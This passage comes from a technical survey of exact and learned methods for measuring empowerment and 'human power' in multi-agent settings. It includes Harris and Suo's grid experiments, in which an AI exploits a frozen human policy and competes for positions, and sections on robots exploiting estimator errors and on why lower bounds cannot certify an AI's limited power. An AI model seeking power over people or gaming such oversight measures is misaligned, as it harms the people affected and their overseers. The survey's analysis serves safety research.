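| 3 | 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 40% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The average score is the information that the current mixture carries, so it can't exceed the empowerment, and the empowerment can't exceed the highest score. After two rounds, the person's empowerment is therefore between 0.317 and 0.381 bits. A researcher can stop once this range is narrow enough. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stopped at a gap of $10^{-8}$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On the first 150 states, their results matched those of an independent program to about $10^{-10}$ bits.

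If the starting guess leaves no action out, the algorithm can't get stuck on a mixture that is merely better than its neighbours, because mutual information has a single peak as the mixture varies over a fixed table of probabilities. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, justify preferring their own measure by saying that the best mixture is hard to find because the problem is non-convex, which would allow false peaks. That is wrong for the one-step case they discuss, where the difficulty comes from the size of the table. Their 2026 paper says only that the mixture is typically harder to find.

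### How the cost grows

When an agent looks several steps ahead, each row of the table stands for a sequence of actions. With five actions on an open grid, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ ten-step sequences, which can end in 221 different cells. If the agent sometimes slips, each starting cell needs its own table of about 2.2 billion entries, and the algorithm has to go through them all in every round.

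Without slips, a program only has to count the cells within reach and take the logarithm, which gives $\log_2 221 \approx 7.79$ bits. This is why many exact studies use deterministic worlds. Counting is less useful when several agents act, because one agent's unpredictable behaviour is noise in another's channel even if the world is deterministic.

Each added agent also multiplies the number of joint states, which specify every agent's position. On a three-by-three grid, one agent has 9 possible positions, two have 81 joint positions and three have 729. If each agent has five actions, the number of combinations of joint state and joint action is 45 for one agent, 2,025 for two, 91,125 for three and more than four million for four.

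Hidden information has a similar effect, since an agent's beliefs become part of the state. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, put a single agent on a five-by-five grid with two food sources. The agent stops moving permanently if it runs out of energy, and it can tell whether a source holds food only by standing on it. Its belief about each source can be any probability from 0 to 1, so they made the calculation possible by rounding beliefs to a finite set of values. Agents that maximised empowerment mostly stayed around one food source, where they had more control over what they observed. Agents that maximised the variety of their future actions moved between both. The policies were calculated directly, so a failure of training can't explain the difference.

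### Backward induction for human power

The computation needed to calculate human power grows much more slowly with the number of steps. The exact method is backward induction, which starts at the end of a task and works back to the beginning. It requires that no state can recur, which a designer can ensure by including the time in the state.

Suppose the person's goal is to get into the room, the robot sets the lock at random before each of two attempts, and the person's discount factor is 0.9. A person already in the room has a capability of 1, and a person still in the hall after the last attempt has 0. With one attempt left, the capability is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. With two left, it is $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.45) = 0.6525$. The second calculation reuses the 0.45 without recomputing it. In a closed world of 221 cells with five actions and ten steps, calculating the capability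 from every starting cell, with every cell as a goal, requires about 2.4 million such averages.

A program can't calculate a state's empowerment over final states from the empowerment of the states that follow it. Suppose a fork leads to two corridors, and at the end of each corridor the agent can choose between two rooms. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment at the end of either corridor. At the fork, it has 2 bits if the four rooms are all different, but only 1 if both corridors lead to the same two rooms. The values at the ends of the corridors are the same in both cases, so the program has to use the full list of outcomes to calculate the value at the fork.

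Definitions that count the whole path as the outcome are easier to compute, because the path already records which corridor the agent took. For an agent that can see the full state, empowerment with $n$ steps left then follows from empowerment with $n-1$ steps left:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)}\left[\,I(A;S' \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathfrak{E}_{n-1}(S')\,\right].$$

In the example with a hub and four open rooms, the number of possible paths grows from 1 to 5, 9 and 13 as the person gets more steps, and the last count gives the $\log_2 13$ bits reported earlier. Even in this small example, the calculation requires a separate search for the best mixture of actions in each state, whereas calculating capability requires only an average.

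Calculating human power is circular when a robot is involved, because a person's capabilities depend on what the robot will do, and the robot chooses its actions by their effect on those capabilities. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version avoids this by doing the calculations in a fixed order at each state. The program first works out how the person would act towards each goal, cautiously assuming that the robot will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out by an earlier commitment. It then finds the robot's policy from the values of later states. Finally, it computes the person's actual capabilities under that policy, and from them human power at that state.

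Backward induction has no last state to start from in a world where people can retrace their steps. Heitzig and Potham show that the equations for the person's behaviour still have at least one solution there, but may have several. Their argument doesn't guarantee any solution to the robot's equations, although they conjecture that a suitable method could single out a main solution. "Exact" human power may therefore be ambiguous in such a world unless the designer adds a clock. Backward induction also has to visit every joint state, so adding agents increases the computation it needs, just as it does for empowerment. Heitzig and Potham plan to address worlds too large for backward induction in a paper on approximation.

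### Interference, coordination and a game companion

In *Perception–Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Philippe Capdepuy, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv extended this framework to agents that share an environment. They treated the agents as senders whose signals can interfere with one another and studied how coordination changes how much information each can transmit.

Suppose, for example, that two people stand on opposite sides of a narrow doorway, and either can get through by stepping forward unless the other steps forward at the same moment. If both step forward at random half the time, each has 0.322 bits of empowerment, the same as at the half-locked door. If they agree to take turns, each has 1 bit on their own turn and 0 on the other's, an average of 0.5 bits. Both gain, even though each gives up every second turn. A calculation that holds the other person's random behaviour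 fixed misses this gain, because the gain requires both people to change.

Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton applied empowerment to a computer-controlled game companion in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016). Their aim was a companion that would support the player without separate rules for each game. As a weighted sum, the three capacities that coupled empowerment maximisation combines are

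$$w_C\,\mathfrak{E}_C + w_P\,\mathfrak{E}_P + w_T\,\mathfrak{E}_{C\to P},$$

where $C$ is the companion, $P$ is the player and the last term is the companion's transfer empowerment over the player. The companion's own term gives it a reason to stay alive and mobile, and the player's term gives it a reason to keep the player's options open. The transfer term rewards staying where it can affect the player.

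How helpful such a companion is depends on the weights. Suppose the robot at the door can keep a working lock or jam it open for good. If it keeps the lock and expects to use it at random, the robot has 1 bit of empowerment and the person has 0.322 bits. The robot's transfer empowerment over a person who tries the door half the time is also 0.322 bits. If it jams the lock open, the person has 1 bit and the other two terms are 0. Equal weights favour the working lock by 1.644 to 1. The robot jams the lock open only if the person's term has almost twice the weight of each of the others.

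### Harris and Suo's human and AI on a grid

The most detailed exact study of power between two agents uses POWER, the average value an agent could obtain over randomly drawn rewards, instead of empowerment. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) ran it for *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a series on whether AI systems that learn faster than people would compete with them by default. Their company, Gladstone AI, later released the code as POWERplay so that others could repeat and extend the experiments.

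The experiments began with one agent on a grid. When it planned a short way ahead, its POWER was highest in cells with many options nearby. When it planned far ahead, its POWER was concentrated in fewer cells, near the centre of the grid.

A second agent makes the original definition ambiguous. POWER uses the value of an optimal policy, but what is optimal for each agent now depends on the other's policy. The natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, but a game can have many of these. Harris and Suo avoid the choice by computing the two policies in turn:

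1. Draw a reward function for the human and one for the AI from a joint distribution.
2. Find the human's best policy while the AI moves at random. This represents a person who has learned to live in a world without a capable AI.
3. Freeze the human's policy and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Let both policies run together, record the value each agent obtains from every state, and average over many draws.

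The human's POWER is then

$$\text{POWER}_H(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right],$$

where $\pi_H$ is the frozen policy and $\pi_A$ is the AI's response to it. The AI's POWER has the same form with the roles exchanged. The two numbers have different meanings, however. The AI's POWER is the most it could obtain against this human, while the human's is what an outdated policy obtains once the AI has arrived.

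The main experiment used a three-by-three grid. The two agents could pass through each other and share a cell, so neither could block the other. Harris and Suo drew the reward for each of the 81 joint states independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. They controlled how similar the agents' goals were by setting the correlation between their rewards. They then computed the correlation between the two agents' POWER across the 81 states.

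With identical rewards, both agents had the same POWER in every state because they always received the same reward at the same time. The human's POWER rose when the AI had more room to move. It was slightly higher with the human in a corner and the AI in the centre (0.9206) than with the positions reversed (0.9139), because only the AI's policy accounted for the other agent.

With independent rewards, the correlation between the agents' POWERs fell to about −0.5, so states that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less. Harris and Suo compared three positions. The human had the most POWER in the centre with the AI in a corner, less when the AI was also in the centre, and the least when the human was in a corner. The AI's POWER also rose towards the centre but hardly depended on where the human was. Harris and Suo suggest that the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy almost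 perfectly. They call the overall pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

Harris and Suo also tried intermediate cases, giving the agents identical rewards with probability $\beta$ and independently drawn rewards otherwise, so that the correlation between the rewards was $\beta$. The correlation between POWERs stayed negative until $\beta$ reached about 0.2. In this scheme, $\beta = 0.2$ means that the AI shares the human's goals completely in one draw out of five and has unrelated goals in the other four, so the result does not mean that an AI's goals must overlap with a person's by 20%. Harris and Suo caution that the curve depends strongly on how one mixes the two cases. They also note that correlation is a crude measure of alignment, because two reward functions can assign similar rewards to most states while the AI's favourite state is among the human's worst.

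### Why unrelated goals produced a conflict

The two agents end up at odds, even though they cannot touch each other and have unrelated goals, because each reward belongs to a joint state. The human's reward therefore depends partly on where the AI stands. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, the AI could not affect the human's POWER on this grid.

A one-step version can be solved by hand. The human chooses between two cells, and the AI either has a fixed position or also chooses between two cells. Each combination of positions has a random reward between 0 and 1. As in the experiment, the human chooses as if the AI moved at random, and the AI responds to that choice. The table gives the human's average reward, and its second row shows what changes if the human learns how the AI will respond.

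| | AI cannot move | AI has two options, unrelated goals | AI has two options, same goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's policy frozen | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.783 |
| Human learns the AI's response | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.800 |

An AI with unrelated goals can make it harder for the human to pick a good outcome in advance, even without trying to hurt them, because its choice is effectively random from the human's side. The first row has the same pattern as the grid, where more options for the AI help a human who shares its goals and harm one who does not. With a frozen policy, the AI's second option helps on average when the agents share goals in more than 30% of cases.

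In the second row, the harm disappears because a human who knows how the AI will respond to each choice can again pick the better of two random outcomes. On a larger grid, the AI might still do harm by moving to places from which the human's preferred states are hard to reach. But the one-step case shows that a frozen human policy can produce a conflict that a human who kept learning would avoid.

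### How much depends on the AI learning faster

Harris and Suo defend freezing the human's policy by analogy with evolution. People learn so much faster than other species evolve that nature appears to stand still, and an AI running at electronic speed might see people the same way. Freezing the policy gives the AI all the advantages of moving last, because it knows the human's policy and optimises fully against it, and the human never responds.

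The assumption is most plausible for an AI far more capable than people, and Harris and Suo accept that it fits less well before AI reaches that point. Before then, people would notice that their old habits no longer worked and could change them, restrict the AI or switch it off, none of which the experiment includes. It also assumes that both agents see the whole state. A reader asked whether two agents with identical goals might still fight over resources if neither could be sure what the other was doing, and Harris and Suo replied that little can be learned from the model about imperfect information.

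They give the same answer about chess. A strong position is valuable partly because it lets a player respond to whatever the opponent does, and both players have the same narrow aim of winning. Their definition could describe only a game in which one player had fixed a policy and a vastly faster opponent had worked out how to beat it, so it is of little use for studying rivals of similar ability, such as two AI systems or two companies.

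A later post in the series, *Instrumental convergence*, moves to a grid with a more complicated layout and adds a simple physical interaction between the agents. Harris concludes from the series that agents whose final goals do not compete still tend, on average, to compete over useful positions, "at least, in the settings we looked at". He calls this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with different goals tend to want the same means. The experiments give the thesis a concrete form that others can test. They are much weaker as evidence about real AI systems, because the result follows from the chosen rewards and the frozen human, neither of which came from observing people or trained systems.

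### Exact values as a check on estimates

Exact values are most useful for testing the trained networks that replace them in larger worlds. At the half-locked door, an estimate of 0.25 bits for the person's empowerment would be more than a fifth too low. If a method's average estimate should never exceed the true value but the method keeps returning 0.4 bits there, the method or the code is wrong. Researchers can also check whether an estimator ranks states correctly, which matters more than the number of bits if an agent uses the estimates to choose where to go.

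An estimator that passes such a test may still have large errors in a world too large for exact calculation. A network can nearly memorize the values of all 81 joint states of a small grid, but in a large world it must estimate values for states it has never visited. Small exact studies also assume a fixed opponent, a fixed rule for the other agent's behaviour, or a set order for computing the policies. When several agents learn at the same time, each change in one agent's policy alters the channel for the others, so exact values calculated before the change no longer apply.

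## How trained networks estimate empowerment

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires the probability of every outcome of every action sequence, which nobody has for a large world. A program can instead act, record what happens, and train a neural network on the records. The network can learn to infer which action led to an outcome, predict the outcome, match actions to outcomes, or estimate a person's chance of reaching a goal. Each approach has its own errors, and whether it tends to underestimate or overestimate the true value matters for safety.

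### Guessing the action from the outcome

If an observer can tell from the outcome which action an agent took, the action probably made a difference. To express this in bits, we can write mutual information from the action's side:

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s).$$

The program knows the first term, because it chose the action probabilities $\omega(a\mid s)$. The second term depends on $p(a\mid s,s')$, the probability that action $a$ was the one that led from $s$ to $s'$. The program doesn't know this, so it trains a decoder $q(a\mid s,s')$ to approximate it. Putting $q$ in place of $p$ gives

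$$I(A;S'\mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s') - \log_2 \omega(a\mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 for a perfect decoder and positive for any other, so leaving it out can only lower the result. Empowerment is the maximum of mutual information over all action probabilities, and therefore

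$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s') - \log_2 \omega(a\mid s)\right] \;\le\; I(A;S'\mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The left-hand side is the *variational lower bound*. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit it to David Barber and Felix Agakov (2003), and its use for control to Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende's *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Zhao, Lu and colleagues write in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) that Mohamed and Rezende estimated open-loop empowerment, and that later methods extended the approach to agents that react as they go. Zhao and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round, although their text correctly calls the quantity a lower bound.

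Methods of this kind train up to three networks on records of a state, an action and the state that followed. The decoder's loss is $-\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')$, the usual loss for a classifier, so it improves by giving more probability to the action that the agent really took. The *source policy* $\omega$ chooses the actions used for measuring. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r = \log_2 q(a\mid s,s') - \log_2 \omega(a\mid s).$$

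If the agent should also seek states with high empowerment, a separate control policy moves it through the world and receives the estimates as its reward. The control policy can behave quite differently from the source policy. If a door is locked half the time, the source policy best measures empowerment there by trying the door 40% of the time, while the control policy would look for a door that is never locked.

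### The decoder at the half-locked door

Suppose the robot locks the door half the time and the source policy chooses "stay" and "try" equally often. The person ends up in the hall three times out of four. If the person is in the room, a perfect decoder gives "try" a probability of 1. If the person is in the hall, it gives "stay" a probability of 2/3 and "try" 1/3. The reward for staying is $\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} + 1 \approx 0.415$ bits. The reward for trying is 1 bit if the door opens and about −0.585 bits if it doesn't, an average of 0.208. The overall average is 0.311 bits.

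The averages of 0.415 and 0.208 are also the scores that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computed for the two actions in its first round, because both methods alternate between the same two steps. The exact algorithm computes the perfect decoder for the current mixture of actions, then shifts the mixture towards the actions with higher scores. The learned method approximates both steps from samples.

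An estimate can be too low because the decoder is poor or because the source policy uses the actions in the wrong proportions. With the true capacity at 0.322 bits, the door shows the two errors separately:

| How often the person tries | Decoder | Estimate (bits) | Lost through the choice of actions | Lost through the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Perfect | 0.322 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | Perfect | 0.311 | 0.011 | 0 |
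| 50% | Gives "stay" 90% after every hall | 0.094 | 0.011 | 0.218 |
| 50% | Ignores the outcome | 0 | 0.011 | 0.311 |
| Never | Perfect | 0 | 0.322 | 0 |

An overconfident decoder can make the estimate far too low. If the decoder in the third row gave "stay" a probability of 99% instead of 90%, the estimate would be about −0.67 bits, although real mutual information is never negative. More training would fix this, but it would not help in the last row, where the decoder has no attempts to learn from.

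The bound holds only on average. Over 100 attempts with a perfect decoder and even use of both actions, the average reward has a standard error of about 0.057 bits, so it will exceed the true capacity of 0.322 bits more than four times in ten. A decoder may also memorise its training records and score too well on them, so researchers need to measure the bound on fresh records.

### Longer sequences and copied actions

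Adding up one-step estimates can miss an agent's influence entirely. Belikov gives the example of an agent that chooses 0 or 1 twice, after which the environment shows whether the two choices differed. Neither choice alone predicts the outcome if the other is random, so both one-step estimates are 0. Together, the two choices determine the outcome, so the estimate for the pair is 1 bit. A decoder therefore has to consider the whole sequence, which is harder to recover the longer it is.

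Agents that react to what they see create the opposite problem. In another of Belikov's examples, a dealer draws random cards and stacks them on a table, while a robot waves left for red and right for black. A decoder that looks at the stack can recover every wave. If the program compares the decoder's predictions with how often the robot waves left overall, it estimates 1 bit of empowerment per card, even though the robot had no effect on the cards.

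The fix is to subtract the log-probability of each action given what the robot had already seen. Once the robot has seen a red card, it waves left with probability 1, so copying adds nothing to the estimate. The corrected estimate can fall below zero, for example if the dealer removes the cards and the decoder has to guess. An open-loop agent avoids the problem because it chooses all its actions before seeing any cards.

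### Predicting the outcome

A network can instead predict the outcome of each action. Mutual information is then $H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A,s)$, which requires the distribution of outcomes for each action and the distribution of outcomes overall. Belikov considers this harder in most environments, because a state usually has many possible successors but few actions that could explain any given one. For example, if a person ends up in either the hall or the room, a simple network that outputs a single bell curve would predict that they are probably somewhere in between.

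This approach also doesn't guarantee that the estimate errs in only one direction. An error in the prediction for each action lowers the estimate, but an error in the overall distribution of outcomes raises it. Suppose a network gives the correct outcome probabilities for staying and for trying the half-locked door, but predicts that the person ends up in the hall and the room equally often, when the room is actually three times as common. Its estimate is 0.5 bits, which exceeds both the true mutual information of 0.311 bits and the capacity of 0.322 bits.

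Zhao and colleagues' method, Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment, learns the dynamics in a form simple enough for its capacity to be calculated directly. It treats the outcome as

$$O = G(s)\,A + \eta,$$

where $A$ is the action sequence, $O$ is the outcome and $\eta$ is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The matrix $G(s)$ records how strongly each part of the action sequence shifts each part of the outcome when the agent starts from $s$. Salge and co-authors had used the same form in 2013 for systems whose dynamics they already knew. Zhao and colleagues train a network to produce $G(s)$ from records of a starting state, a sequence of $H$ actions and the state at the end.

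Few real systems are linear, so two more networks translate observations and action sequences into lists of numbers for which the formula fits better. With $f$ for observations and $g$ for action sequences, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left\|f^{-1}(f(s)) - s\right\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\left\|g^{-1}(g(a)) - a\right\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\left\|G(f(s_t))\,g(a) - f(s_{t+H})\right\|^2.$$

The first two terms penalise translations that lose information, which the method checks by translating back with $f^{-1}$ and $g^{-1}$. The third penalises wrong predictions. The same procedure works on camera images, with a different type of network for $f$.

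### Water-filling

Once the program has $G(s)$, it splits the matrix into separate directions in which the actions can push the outcome. Each direction $i$ has a strength $\sigma_i$. With noise of variance 1, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p_1+\dots+p_k \,\le\, P}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\left(1+\sigma_i^2\,p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the effort the agent puts into direction $i$ and $P$ is its total effort. The limit on effort is necessary. Belikov shows that with continuous actions, an agent can otherwise raise its empowerment without end by making larger movements, and that with no noise at all it can be infinite even for small ones.

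The best division of effort is $p_i = \max(0,\,\nu - 1/\sigma_i^2)$, with $\nu$ chosen so that the efforts add up to $P$. Engineers call this *water-filling* because the efforts match the depths of water poured into a tank with an uneven floor. The floor's height for direction $i$ is $1/\sigma_i^2$, so the water is deeper where a direction is stronger.

Suppose two directions have strengths 2 and 1, so their floor heights are 1/4 and 1. With a total effort of 1, the water rises to 1.125. The strong direction gets 0.875 and the weak one 0.125, for a capacity of about 1.170 bits. An even split gives 1.085 bits, and putting everything into the strong direction gives 1.161. With a total effort of 0.5, the water stays below the higher floor, so the agent does best by putting all its effort into the strong direction.

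This calculation replaces the source policy and the decoder, so the method trains one set of networks to estimate empowerment and one control policy. Zhao and colleagues report that the method needed less data and trained more stably than decoder methods on simulated control tasks. The earlier methods also learned which states had more empowerment in the simple systems, but not in more complicated ones.

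They also call their estimate unbiased, rather than a lower bound. This can be true only if the fitted channel is the real one. Suppose the program describes the person's position as 0 in the hall and 1 in the room, without any translation. Trying the half-locked door moves the person by 0.5 on average. A conveyor belt that always carried the person halfway would have the same average effect. A squared-error loss fits averages, so the network learns $G = 0.5$ in both cases and assigns both the same empowerment. But the true empowerment is 1 bit for the belt, because its two outcomes are always distinguishable, and 0.322 bits for the door.

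The result then depends on the assumed noise level. If the noise matches the actual scatter of outcomes at the door, the formula gives 0.29 bits when the two actions are used equally often. With a noise variance of 0.01, it gives 1.43 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two actions. The translation networks add another arbitrary factor, since doubling every output of $f$ doubles the strengths in $G$ without changing anything in the environment.

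These problems matter less for Zhao and colleagues' goal of making an agent balance unstable systems such as an upright pendulum. The upright position has high empowerment because a small push can send the pendulum either way, and the agent needs only a correct ranking of states to find it. The problems are more serious with several agents, because this loss has no term for the size of the noise that the other agents add.

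### Matching actions with outcomes

Contrastive methods turn estimation into a matching test. The network sees an outcome together with $N$ candidate actions, one of which really led to it, and gives each pair a score $f(x,y)$. A common loss is InfoNCE, short for information noise-contrastive estimation:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}.$$

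Here $x_i$ is an outcome, $y_i$ is the action that led to it, and the other $y_j$ are actions from other records. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right match. Belikov gives the resulting bound as

$$I(X;Y) \ge \log_2 N - L_{\text{InfoNCE}}.$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the loss can't be negative and the estimate can't exceed $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. With 64 candidates, the estimate is at most 6 bits, even for a person whose working switchboard gives them 9 bits of empowerment. The estimate could reach 9 bits only with at least 512 candidates.

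The estimate can be too low even when the true value is far below the ceiling. In the half-locked door example, when both actions are used equally often, a perfect scoring network gives only 0.156 bits with two candidates, half the true value of 0.311 bits. This happens because the wrong candidate is often the same action as the right one, and no network can then do better than chance. The estimate rises to 0.279 bits with eight candidates and is within 0.004 bits of the true value with 64.

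The bound applies to empowerment only if all the candidates come from the same starting state. Training programs usually take them from a batch of unrelated records because that is cheap. Belikov shows that the network then measures a different quantity:

$$I(S,A;S') = I(S;S') + I(A;S'\mid S).$$

The first term measures how well the starting state predicts the next one, whatever the agent does. For example, if two people in different buildings each stand outside a permanently locked door, both have 0 bits of empowerment. If a batch contains equal numbers of records from each building, the network can learn to match each outcome to its building. With enough candidates, the estimate then approaches 1 bit, which is too high for empowerment even though the formula is a lower bound on another quantity.

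Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE) also trains a network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, but its estimates are not capped at $\log_2 N$. Belikov describes InfoNCE as often more stable. MINE's formula subtracts the logarithm of an average over samples. This logarithm tends to be too small in a limited batch, so the estimates can be too high on average even though the method starts from a lower bound.

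### Learning human power

Computing human power doesn't require searching for the best mixture of actions, but backward induction still has to visit every state. Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe how a network could replace backward induction. The network takes a state and a goal and estimates the person's capability for that goal. For each recorded step, the training target is 1 if the new state fulfils the goal, and otherwise $\gamma_h$ times the network's estimate for the new state. At a half-locked door with one attempt left, about half of the targets for the room are 1 and half are 0, so the estimate settles near 0.5 even though the network isn't given the lock's probability. Because the goal is an input, the network can also give estimates for goals that were rare in its training data.

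In the first of two training phases, the program learns how the person would pursue each goal. It draws a goal, lets a simulated person explore, stores the steps and trains a network to predict the value of each action, using squared error. During this phase, the robot increasingly takes the actions worst for the person's current goal, so that the network learns the cautious expectations that Heitzig and Potham assume people have.

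In the second phase, the program freezes the model of the person and trains the robot. It estimates the person's capabilities under the robot's current policy, combines them into human power and bases the robot's reward on the result. When there are many goals, it can estimate the sum of $C^\zeta$ over all goals by picking one goal at random and multiplying its $C^\zeta$ by the number of goals. At the half-locked door with $\zeta = 2$, this gives a target of 2 for the hall and 0.5 for the room. Their average is 1.25, and $\log_2 1.25$ is the 0.322 bits found earlier.

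Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge if the network is flexible enough, but they are less sure about the second phase because the robot's policy and the person's capabilities depend on each other. They have the robot choose actions by a smooth rule so that a small error in its values changes its behaviour only slightly.

Even the first phase can have several solutions in worlds where people can retrace their steps. In an example from the paper's supplement, a person can either repeat an action that earns a reward every time or leave for good and earn nothing. Someone who expects to keep choosing well has more to lose by leaving, and so is more likely to choose well. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a rationality parameter of 0.275, the equations have three solutions, in which the person takes the better action about 73%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. (The supplement prints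 other values, which don't satisfy its equations.) Repeated updates settle at 73% if they start from low values and near 100% if they start from high ones. Two training runs could therefore produce different estimates for the same person without the loss revealing an error in either.

The only runs in the paper use tables of values instead of neural networks. One robot and one simulated person shared a small grid, with a locked door between the person and part of the grid. Any open cell could be the person's goal, and the robot didn't know which one it was. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Training used exploration bonuses that faded over time, and the simulated person received extra rewards for moving closer to their goal. These runs show that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a world of this size, but they provide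 no evidence about how accurately a network would estimate human power.

A search of preprints has not found the paper on approximation that Heitzig and Potham promised in August 2026.

A learned value of human power is neither a lower nor an upper bound, and random errors can push it up. Suppose there are 100 goals, each with a true capability of 0.1. At $\zeta = 2$ the sum is $100\times 0.01 = 1$, which corresponds to 0 bits of power. If the network's estimates are right on average but half of them are 0 and half are 0.2, the sum becomes $50\times 0.04 = 2$, and the person appears to have 1 bit of power, because squaring gives more weight to the estimates that are too high. Training a robot on such values gives it an incentive to steer people into unfamiliar situations, where the network's errors are largest.

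### What changes when other agents learn

Learned estimates, like exact values, go out of date when other agents change their policies. Suppose a program trains a perfect decoder while the robot locks the door half the time and the person tries the door as often as they stay. The robot then changes its policy, and the program updates its estimate without retraining the decoder. The table shows the updated estimate with new records and with the old ones.

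| Robot's new policy | True empowerment (bits) | Old decoder, new records | Old decoder, old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always unlocks | 1 | 0.708 | 0.311 |
| Always locks | 0 | −0.085 | 0.311 |

With new records, the old decoder's estimate is inaccurate but never too high on average, because the lower bound holds for any decoder. With old records, the program estimates 0.311 bits of empowerment for a person behind a permanently locked door. This is a practical risk because many reinforcement learning programs reuse a large store of past steps so that they need less new data. When the other agents are learning, a program has to discard or reweight old records, or give the network the other agents' current policies as input.

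Methods that calculate power from a learned model are less protected against error when the environment changes. A Gaussian channel or a capability network keeps producing its old values until enough new examples correct it, and those values can exceed the true power.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 scheme avoids part of the problem by modelling the person independently of the robot's current policy. The modelled person considers only which actions the robot has committed not to take. This keeps the first phase valid while the robot learns, but the modelled person never learns from experience. If the robot always unlocks the door but could still lock it, a modelled person who wants to enter sees no advantage in trying and tries only half the time. Their estimated capability for entering the room is then 0.5, when an experienced person's would be 1. The estimate rises once the robot commits to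 leaving the door unlocked. Heitzig and Potham want robots to make such commitments, so the underestimate is partly intentional.

Measuring another agent's empowerment also requires information that a robot may not have. A decoder for a person's actions requires records of those actions, and someone has to decide whether an action is a step, a spoken request, or a plan for a whole afternoon. A robot also can't order a person to try every action. Without a simulator or a model that can predict the results of untried actions, it learns only from what the person happens to do, so it can estimate only their effective empowerment.

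Records of goals can give a lower bound on empowerment without a list or any record of actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that their bound for interaction logs is also a variational lower bound, with a decoder that guesses the person's goal and sees only which goals the events fulfilled. Goal revelation never exceeds empowerment, so the 1.37 bits in the earlier example with four goals, calculated from the person's goals and which of them the events fulfilled, are also a lower bound on the person's empowerment.

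### When a lower bound is the wrong tool

A robot that trains to raise someone's power will exploit errors in its estimates of that power. If the estimate is a lower bound measured on new records, the robot can't exploit overestimates for long. A reliable estimate of 3 bits means that the person's behaviour carries at least 3 bits of information about the future, however poor the decoder is. A lower bound is therefore a reasonable training signal, provided that the state description contains things people care about.

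A lower bound on empowerment can still mislead a robot choosing between two situations. Suppose a workshop gives a person 5 bits of empowerment, but the decoder recovers only 1 because the tools have complicated effects. A bare corridor gives 2 bits, of which the decoder recovers 1.8. A robot that follows the estimate moves the person to the corridor, and the person loses 3 bits of empowerment even though the estimate rises. The bound guarantees only that the true empowerment in each place is at least the estimate, so the place with the higher estimate can have less empowerment.

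A lower bound on empowerment can't establish that an AI system has little power, because the true value may be much higher. An estimate near 0 might mean that the AI can't affect much, but it might equally mean that the decoder is untrained, that the effects appear after the last recorded step, or that the AI never used its most powerful actions during the test. InfoNCE also has a ceiling, so with 64 candidates, the estimate for an AI whose power keeps growing would level off at 6 bits and look stable. A high estimate is still useful as a warning, because it shows that the AI has at least that much influence.

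A certificate would need an upper bound on empowerment, and such bounds exist for a single step. One is the highest score in any one round of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which is 0.415 bits in the first round at the half-locked door. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove that human power at $\zeta = 1$ is another upper bound if the person is fully rational and every outcome counts as a goal. This bound is 0.585 bits at the same door. The formula for human power can also be applied to an AI's actions instead of a person's.

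Both upper bounds require the outcome probabilities of every available action, including any that nobody has seen the AI take. Suppose testers observe two actions with the same effects as staying and trying, and correctly calculate 0.322 bits. If the AI has a third action that reliably produces some new outcome, its true empowerment is $\log_2(2^{0.322}+1) \approx 1.17$ bits. The testers can't discover this from records of the first two actions, however many they collect. Observing some of what a person can do is enough to set a lower bound on their power, but setting an upper bound on an AI's power requires knowing everything it could do. A network trained on the AI's past behaviour can't supply that knowledge, so it has to come from the system's design, such as a fixed list of permissions that the AI can't change.

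## Tests of learned estimates in large environments

Before 2026, researchers had tested learned estimates of potential empowerment mostly on pendulums, small mazes and other simple simulations. Newer estimators run in a survival game, on simulated robots and on copies of real websites. Nobody can calculate exact potential empowerment in environments this large, so most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers look at where an agent goes when it follows an estimate, and at whether the estimate is high where people would expect.

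### Measuring empowerment with skills

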